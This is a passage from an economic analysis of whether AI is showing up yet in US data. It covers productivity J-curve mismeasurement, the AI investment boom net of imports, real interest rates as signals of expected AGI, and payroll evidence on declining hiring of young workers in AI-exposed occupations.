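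The usual reply is that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, report that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 used AI tools by late 2024, ahead of personal computers and the internet at a comparable stage. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this argument, pointing out that the research behind the 40 percent figure put AI's share of working hours at only 0.5 to 3.5 percent, and that a personal computer was expensive while a chatbot can be free.

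Both sides have good evidence, but about different delays. Chatbots run on computers that people already own, so slow adoption should delay AI much less than it delayed electricity. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that firms take a long time to reorganize, and fast sign-ups are little evidence against that. Tabarrok notes that in the Census survey, 94.6 percent of answers in the winter of 2023–24 reported no effect of AI on the business's total employment. Two years later, when several times as many firms used AI, the figure was 95.7 percent. Forecasts of a rapid transformation depend on firms reorganizing as quickly as they sign up, and there is little sign of that yet.

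### How undercounting produces a J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) turned the undercounting argument into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose an insurance company takes 50 people off claims for six months to redesign its procedures around AI. The company pays the same wages and settles fewer claims, so its measured productivity falls, even though the new procedures will last for years. American GDP counts machines, software and research as investment, but not most training or redesign.

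A few years later, the new procedures let the company settle more claims with the same staff and computers. Statisticians see more output without more inputs and record a rise in TFP. Part of that rise is the return on the earlier, uncounted investment. Official growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error dips and then rises like a J.

For the whole economy, let true output be official output plus uncounted intangible investment. The error in official TFP growth is then

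official growth − true growth = (*s* × growth of the stock) − *h* × (growth of the investment − official growth)

Here *h* is the share of true output that firms put into uncounted investment, and *s* is the share they earn from the stock of past investments. In a hypothetical example, true TFP grows by 1.5 percent a year throughout.

| | Build-up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Uncounted investment, share of true output (*h*) | 4% | 6% |
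| Growth of that investment | 50% | 0% |
| Earnings of the stock, share of true output (*s*) | 2% | 7.5% |
| Growth of the stock | 35% | 5% |
| Error in official growth | −1.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Official TFP growth | 0.2% | 2.0% |

During the build-up, the stock adds 0.02 × 35, or 0.7 points, and the missing investment subtracts 0.04 × (50 − 0.2), or about 2 points. During the harvest, firms still invest more than before, but the investment has stopped growing, and the returns on the larger stock outweigh that investment. The official figures would show productivity growth rising tenfold although the true rate had not changed.

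Some writers also use "J-curve" for a real dip in a firm's performance while it learns to use a new tool. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that most factories that adopted AI suffered disruption at first and improved later. This is evidence of slow reorganization, but it doesn't show that GDP omits anything.

### Estimates from stock prices

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used stock market values to estimate assets that accountants do not record. When investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect unrecorded ones. The longer working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), compares the market value of American companies with their assets from 1962 to 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, and each dollar of research spending with roughly $1.50 to $2.80.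 The researchers had no such data for computers and software, so they relied on earlier research and assumed $10 of market value per dollar, which implies $9 of unrecorded assets for each dollar recorded.

Assuming a multiplier of ten, true TFP was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. About four-fifths of the gap came from software and most of the rest from computer hardware. Research made little difference, because companies have invested in it at a steady rate for so long that the investment and returns missing from the official figures roughly cancel out. A smaller multiplier shrinks the gap.

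The 15.9 percent gap built up over decades, so it can't explain every disappointing productivity figure. It had already reached 11.3 percent by the end of 2004, and after that it added only about 0.3 points a year to growth. The undercount for software peaked at around 1.25 points a year in the late 1990s, when official productivity was booming, and seems to have been small when Solow made his complaint in 1987. By these estimates, computers were slow to raise measured productivity mainly because firms were slow to adopt them and to reorganize.

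Undercounting could not explain the slowdown after 2004 either. Official annual TFP growth was 1.23 percentage points lower in 2005–2017 than in 1995–2004. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included the hidden investment, the drop grew to 1.49 points, because the correction raised growth more in the earlier period. A correction of the same size in both periods would not change the difference between them, so uncounted investment can hide an acceleration only if it distorts measured growth more than it used to.

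*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. In the United States, official figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year because of software, and by up to 1.6 points in 2019 once the researchers added research and organizational spending. The errors were much smaller in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. The researchers suggest that American firms spend more on reorganizing around new software, and Europe and Japan are therefore further behind than official figures show.

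These estimates are fairly rough. Bounfour and colleagues had no software figures for individual companies, so they applied industry averages, and they used a Japanese survey to estimate software subscriptions in all five countries. Where a country's result implied negative hidden investment, they replaced it with the average for all countries. The method also assumes that investors price companies correctly. During a stock market bubble it would count inflated share prices as hidden investment, so it is risky to apply to AI now.

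### The claim that a harvest has begun

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". Ma (2026) sets out Brynjolfsson's reasoning in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. BLS had just cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected GDP to have grown at a 3.7 percent rate in the fourth quarter. More output from fewer workers than previously estimated meant higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

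The economist Alex Imas took a similar view in March. Imas had expected AI's gains to reach the national statistics soon, and thought the latest revisions showed the first signs of them. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told clients that he saw no trace of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. He wrote that there may or may not be a J‑curve effect for AI.

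Brynjolfsson also has a financial interest in the subject. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses introduce AI. Firms are more likely to want its services if they believe the productivity gains from AI have begun. That doesn't make him wrong, and he published the J-curve research years before the current boom. The article also objects that the data are noisy, that they can't show what caused the growth, and that spending on data centers may account for much of it.

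Later figures have weakened his case. BLS's revised figure for 2025 productivity growth is 2.1 percent, well below his 2.7. In the Kansas City Fed bulletin *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that a few industries account for most of the productivity gains since late 2022 and that AI adoption explains little of the shift.

The claim also fits awkwardly with the J-curve model. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors simplified the formula for their estimates by assuming that hidden assets grow at the same rate as ordinary capital. Under that assumption, official growth is too low whenever uncounted investment grows faster than the growth rates of TFP and ordinary capital added together. In 2025 those rates were 0.8 and 2.7 percent, so the threshold was 3.5 percent. The number of firms using AI rose by two-fifths in a year, so their spending on training and redesign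 has probably grown by more than 3.5 percent, unless they have cut back elsewhere. If so, the United States is still in the build-up. Early adopters may already be harvesting, and Brynjolfsson describes a small group of "power users" who have automated whole processes, but there are too few of them to explain the national figures.

### How much growth the J-curve could hide

Even a very capable AI could leave official growth at 2 percent if firms put nearly all of the extra output into uncounted investment. Official output equals true output × (1 − *h*). If official output grows 2 percent a year while true output grows 5 percent, the counted share has to shrink every year by a factor of 1.02 ÷ 1.05. Starting from zero, *h* after *n* years is

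*h* = 1 − (1.02 ÷ 1.05)^*n*

| Years of hidden growth | True growth of 5% | True growth of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 13.5% | 45.1% |

These shares come on top of whatever uncounted investment firms already make. They keep rising because a constant level of uncounted investment lowers measured growth only in the year it starts. After three years, with official GDP at around $34 trillion, firms would need $3.1 trillion a year of extra uncounted investment to hide 5 percent annual growth, and $14.7 trillion to hide 15 percent. The business investment that GDP does count, from office buildings to software, totals about 14 percent of GDP, or $4.8 trillion.

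Uncounted investment therefore could not hide growth of 15 percent, but growth of 5 percent is harder to rule out on arithmetic alone. If each counted dollar came with nine uncounted ones, $3.1 trillion of uncounted investment would require about $340 billion a year of extra spending on AI hardware and software, which is plausible in the current boom. But much of that money pays for data centers that rent out computing power, while the reorganization has to happen at the customers' firms and takes staff time. If reorganizing took hours in proportion to its value, the average full-time employee would spend more than three hours a week on it. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for half that time.

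The largest past estimate of the undercount is Bounfour and colleagues' 1.6 points. Adding it to the past year's measured productivity growth of 2.4 percent suggests that actual growth was at most 4 percent. Some of that undercount existed in 2019, before generative AI, so the hidden acceleration would be less than 1.6 points.

Another check is the labor share. When firms pay people to create assets that the statistics don't count, the wages are still counted, so pay should make up a larger share of measured output. Hiding growth of 5 percent for three years would raise a labor share of 53 percent to about 58 percent. Instead, the share has fallen to its lowest level on record. Hidden investment could still have occurred if automation or inflation lowered the share by more than the investment raised it.

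The J-curve cannot explain the absence of job losses, because it distorts measured output but not employment counts. An analyst who spends the year redesigning procedures is still on the payroll. If half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared, payroll records would show it even if GDP was mismeasured. An explanation for why those jobs still exist has to rely on late adoption or slow reorganization instead. Reorganization may even add jobs for a while, since people have to carry it out.

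### AI that works like a remote employee

Electric motors required new factories, but an AI that could do everything a remote employee does might fit into firms as they are. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected weaker systems to take so much tedious work to integrate that companies would still be struggling with them when a "drop-in remote worker" arrived. The economic effect could then jump suddenly after years of modest results.

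The argument that companies could adopt AI workers faster than earlier technologies has some merit. Companies already know how to give a remote worker an account, assign tasks and check the results. A good human recruit becomes useful within months, without the company having to rebuild its office. An AI recruit could also read every manual on its first day, and the company would train one and then copy it. On this view, past technologies took a long time to adopt because they could not adapt to how people worked.

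However, a remote employee must do more than complete tasks. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that Imas and his co-authors distinguish competence in individual tasks from the ability to coordinate work within a firm, and argue that the timing of AI's effects may depend on when it reaches each. Soto and colleagues note that, for now, moving from an isolated task to a complete workflow requires costly connections to each firm's own systems. Somebody also has to decide what the AI may see and do, and answer for its mistakes. AI is furthest ahead in programming, where *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that firms have bought the tools but lag in specifying and verifying the work.

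Better AI could reduce many of these obstacles to adoption, though probably not those that come from law and responsibility. A delay of one to three years after such a system becomes available seems more plausible than a delay of 25 years. If the system arrived at the end of 2027, large effects should appear in some firms by 2029 and might reach the national figures by 2030. An arrival at the end of 2029 would be too late for any effect to show by 2030.

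People with short timelines who argue that AGI will slot into firms like a new colleague can't later cite the 40 years of electrification to explain why nothing happened. Less reorganization also means less uncounted investment and so a shallower J-curve. These people can still appeal to long delays for today's weaker systems, so ordinary figures in 2026 don't count against Aschenbrenner's version.

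### What would count against the J-curve

Commentators often use the J-curve in a way that can explain any result, attributing slow growth to firms investing and fast growth to those investments paying off. The explanation is testable only if they predict when growth will rise and by how much. Someone who says that AI is already adding 3 points of hidden growth a year should also say when that investment will start to pay off, because firms would not keep spending trillions of dollars on reorganization without a return. Several more years of ordinary growth would then refute the claim.

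Surveys could test the J-curve explanation sooner by asking firms how many hours their staff spend on AI training and on redesigning work. If staff spend only a few minutes a week, the hidden investment isn't there. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors propose a similar test, under which a technology belongs in the same class as electricity only if investment in it generates substantial intangible assets. They would look for those assets in market values, which are easier to inflate than hours spent on training and redesign.

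Comparisons between firms and between countries would also help. By about 2028, firms that reorganized around AI in 2025 should be pulling ahead of similar firms that did not. Outside the United States, the J-curve is a weaker explanation for flat productivity, because Bounfour and colleagues found little hidden investment there. If productivity in Europe and Japan stays flat through 2029 while their firms use AI about as much as American firms do, the more likely explanation is that AI has not yet made those firms much more productive.

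## Investment and interest rates as earlier signals

Productivity figures may lag behind AI by years, but investment should come before it, because a company has to build a data center, connect it to the power grid and fill it with chips before anyone can use it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) writes in *Financing the AI Buildout* that "the near-term economic footprint of AI is strikingly physical." According to Soto and colleagues, a major technology usually gets better and cheaper first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only then do national productivity and employment change. Long-term interest rates could move even earlier than investment, because they depend on what investors expect over the coming decades. Both signals mainly measure what companies and investors believe about AI, which may be wrong.

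### The boom in the national accounts

Spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them has reached about 2.5 percent of American GDP, or $840 billion a year, according to Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). It is still growing fast. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). A month later, BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth, mainly because of stronger investment and consumer spending (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

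Part of the spending pays for higher prices. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that the price of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after falling for decades. The dollar figures therefore overstate how quickly computing capacity is growing.

Other kinds of investment have shrunk. Furman calculates that private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction spending fell 22 percent for factories and 13 percent for offices, after adjusting for costs. Baker thinks the AI boom is partly responsible, since builders in some areas can't find enough workers. The decline has offset much of the rise in AI spending, so total investment has grown only a little as a share of the economy, while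 in Anthropic's extreme scenario that share would have to roughly double.

### How much is left after subtracting imports

GDP counts what a country produces. When an American company installs a $100 server made in Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for the import, which leaves GDP unchanged. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra AI spending goes to imports, with a share of about 90 percent for computers but only 10 percent for construction.

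The best-known estimate of AI's contribution to GDP growth does not subtract imports. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's finding that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP but accounted for 92 percent of its growth in the first half of 2025. Estimates for 2026 that subtract imports are much lower and vary from quarter to quarter.

GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the first quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Soto and colleagues that AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of this after subtracting imports. Net imports of computers and parts were 0.45 points, so the contribution before subtracting them was about 1.2 points. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026) compares the second quarter with a year earlier. Computers and software accounted for 44 percent of growth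 before subtracting imports, and the share was 36 percent on his preferred measure, which subtracts them.

In the third quarter, investment and imports roughly canceled out, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant cited an estimate that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off annualized growth, and linked the surge in imports to a tariff due on December 4. Some of that equipment may have gone into warehouses. If so, statisticians counted it as inventory instead of equipment investment, and the true net contribution to growth was above zero.

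Furman also used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the boom's effect, and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total since mid-2024. This is much less than Knightley's figure implies, since a third of even one ordinary year's growth is about 0.7 percent. The estimates differ partly because Furman leaves out software and counts only spending above its 2015–2022 trend, while Knightley includes growth in computer spending that would have happened anyway. In Furman's model, the Fed also raises interest rates in response to the boom, which reduces other investment. Furman's approach seems better for judging what AI has added to the economy.

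Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the data centers, because people who own shares spend more. Furman puts the combined effect at 0.6 percent. The growth from share prices depends on belief in AI and would fade if that belief did. He estimates that a reversal of both booms would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) also expects growth to stay positive, but warns that a disorderly fall in markets could do more damage. A slowdown of this kind would be weak evidence of what AI can do.

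### Railroads and telecoms

AI investment has already overtaken the telecom boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Railroads are harder to compare because nobody measured GDP in the 19th century, so historians have to reconstruct it. *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (Ahamed, 2026) puts the railroad boom of the 1870s at 2 to 3 percent of GDP. Columbia Business School reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that AI infrastructure investment could average 2.8 percent during the current buildout, more than railroads at their peak. But the newsletter *Financed Like Utilities* puts railroad investment in the 1880s near 6 percent. Depending on which railroad estimate is used, AI investment may be larger than the railroad boom or less than half its size.

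The railroad and telecom booms both ended badly for investors, although both technologies changed the economy. *Financed Like Utilities* reports that the panics of 1873 and 1893 bankrupted hundreds of railroads, and that only about 3 percent of fiber-optic capacity was in use after the telecom bust. Later traffic filled much of the idle track and cable. But AI chips become outdated within several years, so chips left idle by a bust in 2027 would be worth little in 2035.

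A crash would therefore not show that AI had failed as a technology, but it would be more of a problem for insider timelines. If AGI arrives in 2028, computing capacity should be extremely valuable by then, and data center owners should easily find customers. A shortage of credit in 2027 could fit this timeline, but a crash that left servers idle in 2028 would be hard to reconcile with it.

### What the spending can test

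Wachter and Wachter infer companies' expectations from their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion. These figures are worldwide and include some spending unrelated to AI. The economists estimate that the AI sector's productivity must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify such plans. That alone would add a total of 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, which is between Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios. If further breakthroughs follow, the total could reach 58 points.

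The method assumes that companies invest sensibly. Applied to telecom companies in 1999, it would have implied a surge in profits that never came. Companies may also overbuild because each fears losing the market to the others.

High investment is therefore only modest evidence for insider timelines. To use invented numbers, suppose a boom this large had a 90 percent chance of happening if AGI is close, and a 60 percent chance if AGI is decades away but investors are excited about AI. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who thought the two cases equally likely should raise their probability that AGI is close from 50 to 60 percent.

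High chip prices suggest that demand still exceeds supply, but some of that demand comes from AI developers. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 investment partly on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If developers pay for training runs with investors' money, data centers can be full even though few outside customers are paying for the results. A better test is whether revenue from outside customers grows as fast as capacity, and whether chip rental prices stay high as new data centers open.

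Households contribute very little of that revenue. Knightley cites bank records suggesting that 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. That comes to roughly $1 billion a year, compared with $840 billion of investment. Even if the records miss most subscriptions, the return has to come mainly from businesses and from customers abroad.

Spending by firms outside the technology sector is therefore the other important signal. If a transformation is under way, insurers, hospitals and manufacturers should be rapidly increasing their spending on AI services and on the software to connect those services to their own systems. The national accounts would show only part of this increase, because AI subscriptions count as running costs rather than investment and most intangible investment isn't counted. The fall in investment outside AI is also weak evidence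 that other firms aren't responding, because high interest rates and a shortage of builders would also explain it. Company accounts and surveys of AI spending by industry would be better evidence.

These readings would also help explain a slowdown. If companies cut their building plans while data centers are full and rental prices are rising, the likely cause is a shortage of money or electricity. Technology companies increasingly depend on outside lenders and private credit, according to Columbia Business School, so a credit crunch could stop the boom regardless of what AI can do. If servers are idle and rental prices are falling, customers want less AI than the builders expected.

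### Why imminent AGI should raise interest rates

Interest rates reflect the expectations of many more investors than data center spending does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if those investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. When many people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest.

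Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people save less for a future they don't expect to see. Share prices are a worse guide than interest rates because fast growth has opposing effects on them. It raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. Fear of extinction also lowers share prices.

In the simplest model,

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

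Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues set *ρ* to 1 percent and *θ* to 1. Growth of 1 percent then gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent, their definition of transformative AI, gives 31 percent.

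Investors are uncertain about AGI, so they should weigh the possibilities. Suppose consumption normally grows 1.5 percent a year, but there is a 25 percent chance that AGI arrives in three years and raises growth to 10 percent for the seven years after that. In the AGI case, growth over the decade averages (3 × 1.5 + 7 × 10) ÷ 10, or 7.45 percent. Expected growth is

*g* = 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 7.45 ≈ 3.0 percent

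and the ten-year real interest rate is 1 + 3.0, or 4.0 percent.

| Chance of AGI in three years | Expected growth | Ten-year real rate, simple formula | Allowing for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The figures in the last column are lower because a safe bond pays the same whether or not AGI arrives, and its owner needs the money more without AGI. Uncertainty about AGI therefore makes safe bonds more attractive, which lowers their interest rates.

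Chow and colleagues also found support for the link in past data from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, where higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the data cover only a few decades, with overlapping periods, and include no country where AI caused growth close to 10 percent a year for a decade.

### Where real yields are now

The American government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield directly measures the real interest rate. Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95 percent in early December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). In the table, that yield corresponds to about a 10 percent chance of AGI in three years, but the match is weak evidence for that probability. With a *θ* of 2, normal growth alone would give a yield of 4 percent, which is higher than the actual one.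 The ten-year real yield was also around minus 1 percent in 2021, and expectations of long-run growth have changed far too little since then to explain the difference.

Yields have at least moved in the direction the argument predicts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out in *AGI and the EMH* that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Yields then rose, and Chinn (2026) showed in *Is It Real?* that most of the increase between late February and late September was in real yields, with little due to expected inflation.

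Rising yields also have more ordinary explanations than expectations of AGI. Baker reports a common view that AI spending caused most of the past year's rise of about one point in the ten-year Treasury yield, but he suspects the cause is that investors expect the Fed to keep rates higher. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026) links increases in late November to oil prices and expected rate rises in the United States and Europe. Even if AI spending is the main cause, it could raise yields without anyone expecting AGI, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centers compete with other borrowers for the same savings, even in a bubble.

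The gap between short and long yields is more informative. If investors expected growth to take off in three years, ten-year yields should be well above two-year yields. In the example with a 25 percent chance of AGI, the gap is 1.2 percentage points. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives ordinary Treasury yields of 4.86 percent for two years and 5.07 percent for ten, a gap of only 0.21 points. Expected Fed rate rises may be temporarily raising the two-year yield, but the small gap still suggests that few bond investors are betting on an AGI boom around 2030.

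### Yields around the release of new models

If AI affects interest rates, yields should react to news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell rather than rose. The average drop exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks.

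To check whether this was chance, the economists drew 30 random dates, with the same number in each year, and repeated this 5,000 times. Few random draws produced falls as large over the 15 trading days on either side of a release. After correcting for having tested many bonds, they put the chance of such a result at about 4 percent. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time and made weaker assumptions about release dates, gave 8 percent. Neither test gave a significant result after correction over 30 trading days on either side.

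Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. The expected date of AGI moved earlier after 17 of the 30 releases, and the fall in yields was concentrated around those 17. This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predict.

In the simplest model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Thirty releases would lower it by 1.5 points, leaving investors expecting almost no growth. That seems implausible, so either the model is wrong or the yield changes partly reflect something else. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added releases of AI models whose weights anyone can download. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around those releases, and the total effect of all the releases was hard to distinguish from zero.

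Economists have also suggested why good news about AI could lower yields. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept less interest. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AGI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent but pushes the safe interest rate close to zero, as Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, while the people who determine the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), had found that expecting AGI would push rates up.

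Wachter and Wachter's model falls in between. In it, expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year, but the future is so uncertain that the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point. Ordinary changes in monetary policy can move yields by that much. If good models differ even on the direction of the effect, low real yields can't be strong evidence that investors reject insider timelines.

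### Why investors might fail to price in AGI

Yields also depend on what growth would let people buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede that new products can keep money valuable even to people who are much richer. Someone who expects AI to produce an expensive treatment for aging in 2035 has a good reason to save for it.

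Perhaps few traders hold the insider view. Chow and colleagues note that their argument holds even if households are shortsighted, as long as financial markets are not, but the traders who expect AGI would need enough money to move one of the world's largest markets. Many people in AI who expect AGI probably invest in AI companies, which offer a larger return if they are right.

Betting on higher yields also has problems. A trader who shorts long-term bonds profits only when other investors change their minds, and must pay the interest on those bonds until then. If other investors remain unconvinced until AGI arrives, the profit will be of little use, because AGI will have already made the trader rich or killed them. The bet can also succeed for reasons unrelated to AGI. Real yields have roughly doubled since early 2023, so anyone who made the trade when *AGI and the EMH* came out has probably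 done well, even if inflation and the Fed caused most of the rise.

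## What payroll records show about young workers

Payroll records show whom employers are paying, with a delay of only weeks, whereas investment and bond yields reflect what companies and investors expect AI to do. The records are detailed enough to follow a group as narrow as customer service agents in their early twenties. They also provide the best-known evidence that AI may already be affecting beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Because this shortfall is measured against the peers' growth, it is not a count of lost jobs.

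### What counts as displacement

AI displaces workers when fewer people hold a certain kind of job than would have held it without AI. Nobody can observe the number without AI, so researchers count other things. Take an imaginary firm with 100 junior analysts, where 30 leave or win promotion each year and 30 beginners replace them. Its use of AI could show up in four ways:

- **Layoffs.** The firm dismisses 20 analysts, who may then appear in the unemployment figures.
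- **Reduced hiring.** The firm hires 10 beginners instead of 30. It ends the year with 80 analysts, just as it would after the layoffs, but nobody has lost a job. The 20 people affected never worked there, and no record identifies them.
- **Lower pay.** The firm keeps all 100 analysts and pays them less. They are worse off, but AI has displaced nobody.
- **Slower growth than a comparison group.** The firm still has 100 analysts, while teams that can't use AI have grown by a quarter. Since 100 ÷ 125 is 0.8, the analysts have a shortfall of 20 percent. This is displacement only if their team would also have grown by a quarter without AI.

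The 19 percent in the payroll study is a shortfall against a comparison group, and it comes mainly from reduced hiring.

### Why AI might affect beginners first

Much of what beginners bring to an office job is codified knowledge, the written facts and procedures taught in school. Language models learn from text, so they are good at this kind of knowledge. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to put into words. A trainee lawyer or an AI can check a lease against a list of standard clauses, but the trainee's supervisor knows which clause this client will regret. If AI replaces codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge more valuable, a firm needs fewer trainees for each supervisor.

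To test this idea, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they rely on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Since late 2022, employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers has grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may partly reflect a weak market for graduates. The model might also tend to rate knowledge as codified when it can handle that knowledge well.

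Beginners would probably suffer first even if AI could replace workers of all ages equally well. Dismissing people is expensive and unpleasant, so a firm that needs fewer staff often starts by not filling vacancies, which mostly hurts people who don't have a job yet.

### The payroll data and the exposure scores

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, which serves firms with more than 26 million workers. Its sample is a balanced panel, meaning it follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4 percent of the sample, or roughly 340,000 people, far more than the official household survey covers.

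Following the same firms avoids counting a new ADP client's existing staff as new hires, but it leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. Compared with the country as a whole, the sample has too many large firms and manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants, and its workers are more exposed to AI than average. About 30 percent of the records have no job title, and the economists filled in what they could from the same worker's records in other months. ADP helps fund the Stanford lab where they work, but it can review the paper only to protect confidential data.

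The main exposure score comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rate the tasks in a government database of occupations. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. The score therefore measures what AI could speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank the occupations by score and divide them into five groups. Software developers and customer service agents are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are near the bottom of the ranking. For their headline figure, they compare the two most exposed groups with the other three.

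Their second measure is the Anthropic Economic Index, which records how often people use Claude for each occupation's tasks. It also separates automation, where people hand over the whole task, from complementary use. The index covers only one company's product, but it measures actual use.

### The six facts

The economists first report no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose about 4 percent.

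Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations also grew by about 10 percent, so neither being young nor having an exposed job was enough on its own to put someone in a shrinking group. The number of young workers still grew in about 30 percent of the most exposed occupations, compared with 60 percent of the least exposed.

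Third, the divergence has widened since the economists first reported it. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026.

Fourth, the decline in young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs comes from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from it. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages. If AI were causing layoffs, young workers' separation rates should have fallen less in highly exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones, but they fell at least as much. Hiring of young workers, however, fell more in the highly exposed jobs. National data also show no wave of layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the number of unemployed people who had permanently lost their jobs at 1.73 million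 in October, slightly fewer than in June.

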